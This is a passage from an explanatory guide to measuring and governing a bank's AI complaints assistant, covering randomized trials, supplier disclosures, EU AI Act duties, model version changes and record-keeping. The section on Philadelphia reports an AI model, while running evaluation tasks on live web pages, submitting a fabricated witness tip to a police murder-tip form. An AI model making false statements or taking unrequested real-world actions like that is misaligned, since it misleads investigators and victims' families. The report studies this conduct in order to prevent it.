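The figures also describe ChatGPT's users without measuring its effect on them. Some people would have been just as distressed without it, some may have got help because of it, and some may have got worse. More than 170 mental health experts contributed to the changes, and OpenAI reports that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92% on test prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Multiplying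 the remaining 9% for suicide prompts by 1.2 million people would be a mistake, because test prompts may not resemble ordinary conversations. Measuring the effect on users would require comparing how people fared with and without the changes.

### Assigning complaints at random

Handlers tend to deal with difficult cases without the assistant, so comparing the letters they wrote with it and without it will probably make the assistant look better than it is. To remove this bias, the bank's software randomly assigns each incoming complaint to assisted or unassisted handling for one month, 5,000 to each. The bank then counts how many customers in each group reopen their case within three months.

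Suppose 600 of the assisted cases (12%) and 500 of the others (10%) are reopened. The difference is 2 percentage points, and the 95% interval around it is:

Difference ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of cases. The result is 2 ± 1.2 percentage points, or about 0.8 to 3.2, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the bank used the assistant for all 10,000 complaints a month, it could expect about 80 to 320 more reopened cases than without it.

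A rise in reopened cases isn't necessarily bad, because the impact assessment had required each refusal to mention the right to appeal in its first paragraph, and customers who know they can object are more likely to do so. But the letters might instead be vague, so that customers write back to ask what they mean. The bank can distinguish the two by counting how many customers in each group receive more money after reopening a case. If 100 do in each group, the extra 100 reopened cases brought customers nothing except delay. The count should cover all 5,000 customers in each group. The letters influence who reopens a case, so comparing only those who did would undo the benefit of random assignment.

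The bank should also count each case in the group the software assigned it to, even if the handler discarded the draft. Otherwise the hardest cases end up in the unassisted group, and the assistant looks better than it is.

Handlers who work both with and without the assistant may carry habits from one to the other. For example, a handler who has read fifty of the assistant's apologies may start to write similar ones unaided. The bank could avoid this by giving the assistant to 30 of its 60 handlers, chosen at random, but each handler's style would then affect about 167 cases, all in the same group. If differences between handlers account for just 1% of the variation in whether cases reopen, the interval widens from 0.8–3.2 points to about 0–4, and the bank would have to run the trial for longer to get an equally clear answer.

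Companies can run randomized trials as part of ordinary business. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined results from three trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave a coding assistant to randomly chosen developers. Across 4,867 developers, those given the assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the true gain could be from about 6% to 46%. The trials measured staff output, so they can't show whether the companies' customers got better software.

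### When randomising isn't possible

Some effects can't or shouldn't be measured with a randomized trial. A bank that already knows its deadline software prevents lost appeals shouldn't withhold it from half its customers to measure the benefit. It can't give a public web page to only some of the public. If assisted letters increase the ombudsman's workload, customers in both groups face the delay, so comparing the groups won't reveal it. A trial of 10,000 complaints won't reliably detect a harm that happens to one customer a month.

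If every team must eventually have the assistant, the bank can introduce it to one team at a time in random order. If managers have already chosen the order, the bank can compare how much each team's results change. Suppose the share of cases reopened rises from 10% to 13% in a team that gets the assistant and from 9% to 10% in a team that doesn't. The estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. This method, known as difference-in-differences, is reliable only if both teams would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The bank can check whether their rates moved together in earlier months.

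Demirer and colleagues couldn't randomise who adopted AI tools, so they matched each developer who adopted one with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately. Developers may also adopt a tool when they start a busy project, so the researchers chose comparison developers who were also active at that point and matched them on the previous 12 weeks of work. They applied the same method to coding tools without AI to check that adopting a new tool of any kind didn't produce a similar jump.

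These precautions make the results more credible but can't rule out every difference between the groups. Demirer and colleagues also mention a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. Differences in tools and developers may explain some of the conflict between the results, but a bank shouldn't treat a well-matched comparison as equal to a trial.

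A plain before-and-after comparison is much weaker. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), open-source projects averaged 19.2 commits a month before they adopted AI and 7.7 afterwards. From those averages alone, a reader might conclude that AI cut activity by 60%, whereas Demirer and colleagues found that it nearly tripled developers' commits. Projects often slow down with age, whatever tools their developers use. When *From Conversation to Contribution* allowed for earlier trends in its main group of projects, it found no reliable jump at adoption and no significant change in trend afterwards. The bank would make a similar error if it introduced the assistant in January, when complaints about Christmas spending arrive, and compared January with November.

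### Studies that followed customers and patients

Few studies track the people who receive AI-assisted work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) does, in a setting close to the bank's. A software company introduced an AI assistant in stages to about 5,000 customer-support staff, who resolved about 15% more problems an hour with it. Customers also wrote more politely and asked for a manager less often. These results are encouraging, but the assistant used an early language model, and both customer measures would also improve if customers politely accepted wrong answers.

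*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, and measured the quality of care separately from its effect on patients. Some of the clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible errors while they worked. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But when the clinics later asked patients whether they felt better, the answers did not differ significantly between the two groups.

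The reduction in errors may still have helped some patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a benefit to a few would be hard to see in the average. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study, so an independent replication would be useful. The researchers followed up with patients, and a bank could similarly ask customers a few weeks later whether their problem was solved. A customer who wrongly believes she has no claim may answer yes, so staff would also need to recheck some cases.

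### The false tip in Philadelphia

All these methods assume that the organisation knows whom its system affects. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and falsely claimed, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

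According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no homicide investigator had received it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

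The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Whoever wrote them seems to have considered damage to websites but not the person who would read the form. The submission also succeeded as an example task, so nothing in the result would have prompted a closer look.

The usual outside signals also failed. The police weren't Anthropic's customers and had no reason to connect a vague tip with an AI company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right, but here it was largely because a spam filter caught the message, and the police didn't explain why it did. If the message had gotten through, a detective might have spent days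 looking for a witness who didn't exist, and a family might have heard there was a new lead.

Anthropic deserves some credit for finding the tip itself and publishing it, since the police would probably never have found out otherwise. It also notified the other government agencies whose sites were involved in similar cases and briefed the White House. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met the company's representatives. The company is changing how it trains its models to make such behaviour less likely, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

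The bank would face a smaller version of this risk if it let the assistant fill in the ombudsman's online form or write to another bank. It could keep a separate list of every message the assistant sends outside the bank, have someone review each new type of recipient within a day, and put the bank's name and a contact address on every message so that recipients can report a problem without first working out who caused it.

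### Correction, redress, suspension and withdrawal

Measurements protect people only if someone must act on them. The bank should decide in advance which findings will lead to which responses, for the same reason it set its release threshold before seeing the test results.

| What the bank finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| One wrong letter | Sends a correction and restores what the customer lost |
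| The same error in many letters | Finds and repays everyone affected, repairs the cause and repeats the release test |
| Serious harm, or an error of unknown extent | Suspends the use until staff know the cause and extent |
| Harm that returns after repairs, or safeguards that cost more than the assistant saves | Withdraws the use |

Suppose a reviewer notices in June that the bank's assistant has been leaving out refunds for app failures since March. Correcting its instructions protects future customers but does nothing for those who have already paid. The bank has sent 30,000 letters since then. Software checks the ones about late fees against the record of app failures and picks out 450. Staff spend six minutes reconsidering each, or 45 hours in all, and find that 120 customers were due $35 each, a total of $4,200. Only nine of them had complained again, so the bank would have repaid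 just $315 if it had refunded only those who asked.

The bank should send the money without asking customers to apply, along with a letter explaining the mistake in plain terms. Some customers may have lost more than $35, for instance if the fee pushed them into an overdraft, so the letter should also say how to claim for the extra loss. A customer who missed the ombudsman's deadline should get the compensation that the impact assessment proposed. The bank also has to provide redress to people who never complained, such as a joint account holder whose address the assistant revealed. She may need help staying safe more urgently than she needs money.

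While staff look into the missing refunds, the bank could suspend the assistant for late-fee complaints and keep using it for the rest. If nobody can tell which complaints the error affects, the bank should suspend the assistant for all complaints. Someone on duty needs the authority to suspend it immediately, because waiting for the next monthly committee meeting could mean another 10,000 letters.

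Suspending the system also requires enough staff to answer complaints by hand. If the bank has cut the team from 2,000 hours a month to 800, staff can answer only 4,000 of the 10,000 complaints, and the other 6,000 customers wait. Managers would then have a strong reason to keep a faulty system running. The bank can plan for this by keeping some trained staff in other departments, or by deciding beforehand which complaints can safely wait.

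## Suppliers, version changes and records

The bank can suspend its complaints assistant, but it can't repair the underlying model, which belongs to the supplier. The supplier knows how it trained the model, how the model performed on general tests and when a new version will replace it. The bank knows its refund policy and who reads the letters, and with some work it can find out how many letters are wrong. If the assistant starts leaving out refunds in March, the bank sees the fault but can't tell whether the supplier changed something, while nothing looks unusual to the supplier.

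### Validating a model the bank can't inspect

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they advise banks to validate the product anyway. That advice doesn't formally cover generative models, though the bank can still check how much of it works for the assistant.

| What the agencies advise | What the bank can do |
|---|---|
| Understand the design and its soundness | Little for the model; everything for the instructions, documents and checks the bank added |
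| Understand the development data | Very little |
| Understand performance | Test the assistant on its own graded complaints |
| Monitor the product and compare it with outcomes | Sample letters and follow up with customers |
| Document, justify and evaluate any customisation | All of it |

The assistant can offer a refund reliably only if the software added by the bank gives it the refund policy, and validators can examine that software line by line.

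The agencies also let outside parties do the validation. Several small banks that use the same model could pay one firm to test it on a shared set of complaints, but each would still have to test its own policies.

### What suppliers disclose

Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. As *Knowledge Cards* (2026) explains, a card describes a model's intended use, its performance for different groups and its known limitations. System cards came later and also cover the risks of deployment. Large AI companies now publish them with major models, mainly to report general tests of ability, misuse and behaviour.

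Many models still have no card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis that found cards for only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *MetaGAI* (2026) adds that existing cards often lack sections on evaluation and limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found in July that model-card fields were still the largest gap in the documentation of Hugging Face models. It warns that counting completed fields can overstate quality, since a completed field may contain no useful information.

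Commercial suppliers are more relevant to a bank. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 index had new indicators and new companies, but some companies had clearly stopped disclosing some information.

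Most of the companies published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. The index also gives water use and the developer's organisation chart the same weight as a change log or a protocol for withdrawing old versions, which matter much more to a bank. A bank should therefore look up the few indicators it needs and ignore the total.

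In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Suppliers of general-purpose models must prepare one set of documents for regulators and another for companies that build systems on the model. The regulators' set includes the results of the model's evaluation, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page gives the minimum contents of the other set:

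- the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into a system
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable

The list contains no test results or error rates. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the documents as a way to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, so a bank can reasonably ask for more. But if the bank buys a finished assistant instead of building one, the documents go to the vendor that built it.

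The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though suppliers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent suppliers its first formal requests on 24 August. Before enforcement began, suppliers were slow to publish the summaries of training data that the Act also requires. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five, none of them from a major supplier.

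The bank most needs to know how often the assistant misapplies the bank's refund policy. Even perfect supplier documents wouldn't include that number, because the supplier has never seen the policy. The supplier also doesn't know that handlers tend to overlook wrong deadlines, or that customers read "final response" as the end of the matter. The bank can use the documents to rule out an unsuitable model, such as one whose terms forbid the intended use, but it has to test the rest itself.

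### When a deployer takes on a supplier's duties

The bank might fine-tune the model by training it further on the bank's own letters. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act doesn't specify who is then responsible for the modified model. The Commission therefore issued non-binding guidelines, which treat the modifier as the supplier of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the modifier has to document only its changes and the new training data.

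A bank is very unlikely to reach that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text. If the bank fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 200,000 old letters of 500 fragments each, the total is:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

The bank probably won't know how much computation the original took. In that case it can substitute a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Even the lower figure is more than 500 times the computation the bank would use.

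A deployer is more likely to acquire new duties by changing what the system is for. Under the rule as amended in 2026 (European Commission, *Article 25*), a deployer that changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that becomes a provider by using a general-purpose system to rank job applicants, even though it doesn't alter the model. The same would happen to the bank if it used the assistant to rate loan applicants' creditworthiness.

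Other cases are less clear. In one of Schnurr's examples, staff rank applicants by hand but ask a general assistant to summarise their CVs. A loan officer who asks for a summary of an application is in a similar position. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared, and they would probably welcome that argument, but it is a fair one. If every summary brought the full set of provider duties, many deployers would probably ignore those duties.

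If a deployer becomes the provider, the original supplier must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing, but the supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank should check the terms for this restriction before it plans any use in lending.

### Why identical prompts can give different replies

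Turning off a model's randomness makes it choose the highest-scoring next fragment every time, but the scores can still change slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

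Thinking Machines Lab identified the batching of requests as the main cause of this variation. The size of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which can slightly change the scores. If two fragments have almost equal scores, this can reverse their ranking. Every later fragment depends on the earlier ones, so a letter that begins "We are sorry" may end differently from one that begins "Thank you for". The bank's replies can therefore vary with how many requests other customers are sending.

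This affects record-keeping as well as testing. The bank has to store each letter because it can't recover last year's letter by sending the same prompt again, even if the supplier still offers the same version.

### Replacing one version with another

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of version changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Critics pointed out that the newer version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made the programs fail the test although the code inside often worked. The study was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had become less able, but the change would still have broken a product whose software expected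 plain code. The bank's software could fail in the same way if a new version moved the paragraph where the software inserts the ombudsman's deadline.

Model versions also go out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the December 2025 index covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. All three companies have released newer models since, so a bank that filed those disclosures a year ago may have records describing a model it no longer uses.

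Suppose the supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the version behind the assistant. The bank runs its fixed set of 1,000 test complaints through the new version and compares the results with those of the old one. The old version got 20 wrong and the new one gets 18 wrong. Six complaints defeat both, so the new version has fixed 14 errors and introduced 12. With *b* errors fixed and *c* introduced in *n* cases, the change in the error rate is:

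(*c* − *b*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*

This gives −0.2 ± 1.0 percentage points. The new version could be anywhere from 1.2 points better to 0.8 points worse, and the worse end would mean 80 more wrong drafts a month. The 12 new errors may be more informative than the average. If seven of them involve joint accounts, the bank has probably found a real fault that it can try to fix with better instructions. The bank should also run the old version twice, because some verdicts will change by chance.

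Testing the model alone isn't enough if other systems use its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may get worse although nobody has changed them. The bank should likewise measure its automated checks again after a model update.

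If the new version passes, the bank can let it draft 5% of replies for a month and have handlers read all 500 carefully, which takes about 67 hours. If ten are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 1.1% and 3.6%. A sample this size would reveal a serious deterioration but not a small one. The trial also tests the new version on that month's complaints, which the fixed test set can't include.

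After two weeks of testing and a month's trial, the bank has about two weeks left in which it can return to the old version. After that, only the supplier could restore it, as OpenAI restored an earlier version after its sycophantic update. A bank that downloads an openly released model can keep the same version as long as it likes, but it has to run and secure the model itself. The EU also exempts many suppliers of free and open-source models from giving documentation to the companies that build on them.

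To detect changes that come without notice, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) recommends running a fixed test on a schedule. Each week, the bank could use the same 100 difficult letters from customers who are all due a refund, and have software count the replies that omit the refund. Suppose ten replies usually omit it. If the software raises an alarm at 18 omissions, it will give a false alarm about once in 100 weeks at most. If the omission rate doubles, it has about a 73% chance of raising the alarm in the first week. Because the questions never change, the test can't reveal shifts in what users ask, although Darapaneni and colleagues suggest it can.

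### Reconstructing one reply

Nine months after the letter about the $35 late fee, the customer learns that she was due a refund and asks how the bank made the mistake. To answer her, the bank needs a record like this:

| What the bank keeps | What it can find out |
|---|---|
| Her letter, the full prompt and the version of the bank's instructions | What the assistant had to work with |
| The supplier, the dated model version and its settings | Which model wrote the draft, and whether others share the fault |
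| The documents retrieved, with their editions | Whether the assistant saw the refund policy |
| Every draft, including rejected ones | What the model wrote before anyone changed it |
| The result of each check and the version of the judge model | Whether software missed the error |
| The reviewer, the time spent and the edits | Whether a person missed it or introduced it |
| The letter sent and any later use, such as a case summary | Who relied on it |

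A record like this can also show whose fault the error was. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a rule. If the retrieved documents lacked the necessary information, the search failed. If they contained it but the answer contradicted them, the model or its instructions failed. If both the search and the answer look fine, a person should check whether the answer key or the judge is wrong. In a simulation with 600 wrong answers, the rule identified the planted cause 91% of the time.

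The rule works poorly for the late-fee letter. Suppose the assistant retrieved the refund policy but did not use it. The retrieved documents contained what it needed, and every statement in the letter agrees with them, so both tests pass and a reviewer following the rule would suspect the answer key. Comparing the letter with the bank's list of remedies would suggest that the assistant was at fault instead.

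### Keeping records and deleting them

A record of every reply is also a large new store of personal data, and European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more of it than they need for their purpose. Records can also become a liability in court. Darapaneni and colleagues cite US court orders in litigation involving OpenAI as confirmation that stored outputs count as records even if no one has read them.

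Under one proposal, an output becomes a record when someone stores it outside the session, sends it to a person who didn't request it, or relies on it. For other outputs, the organisation would keep only the structure of the record and a hash, a short code computed from the text. A hash can confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can use it to reconstruct a long text such as a letter. It protects short texts poorly, because anyone with a list of customers' names can hash each name and look for a match.

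This saves the bank less than it might seem, because nearly every complaint ends in a sent letter. The saving comes from rejected drafts and abandoned requests, whose text the bank could delete after 30 days while keeping the verdicts it needs for its error rates. The bank must keep sent letters for at least as long as a customer can challenge them, which is longer than the six months she has to go to the ombudsman. It should also keep old editions of its policies, which contain no personal data. If section 4 has changed since the assistant retrieved it, a reviewer needs the old edition to see the text it used.

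If a customer asks the bank to delete her data, the bank can generally keep what it needs to defend a legal claim, but it has to find and delete everything else. Besides the case file, copies may remain in summaries, in the index that the assistant searches and in a cache that reuses answers to similar questions. The cache is particularly risky because it could return an answer written for another customer. Deletion is even harder with a fine-tuned model, because the bank can't reliably remove one customer's letter from it without retraining. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore advise against fine-tuning on personal data by default.

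The supplier may hold copies too. In the 2025 index, OpenAI disclosed enough about its data retention and deletion policy to satisfy the relevant indicator, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic submitted no report, however, so Wan and colleagues had to gather its information themselves. Public policies can change, so the bank needs the supplier's deletion period in its contract.

### What a contract can secure

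A large bank can negotiate terms with its supplier, but a credit union that signs up online usually has to accept the standard terms and protect itself in other ways.

| Term | What a large buyer might secure | What a small buyer can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days' warning of changes and retirements | Choose a dated version, follow the change log and run a weekly test |
| Old versions | Access for a fixed period after a replacement appears | Keep a second supplier's model tested and ready |
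| Logs | Copies on request, and deletion by a set date | Keep its own logs and send the supplier less personal data |
| Audit | Inspection of security and data handling | Read any independent audit that the supplier publishes |
| Incidents | A report within days of any fault that may have affected its letters | Watch the supplier's public notices |

Notice of version changes and access to old versions are probably more useful to the bank than a right to audit the supplier. An auditor at the supplier's offices could find out who can read customers' letters, but not how often the letters are wrong.

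Article 25 offers some protection for high-risk systems. It requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier specifies the information and technical access it will provide. The complaints assistant isn't high-risk, so this requirement doesn't cover it. The AI Office may also publish free, voluntary template terms for such contracts, which would help small buyers most.

A company that builds on a general-purpose model can also complain to the European Commission if the supplier withholds the documents it must provide. The Commission promises confidential handling but doesn't accept anonymous complaints, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A small company may hesitate to accuse the only supplier its product works with. It would be in a stronger position if it could switch suppliers, and its test set makes that easier.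 The company can find out whether it has an alternative by grading another model's replies to the 1,000 complaints in its test set, which takes about 167 hours at ten minutes a draft.
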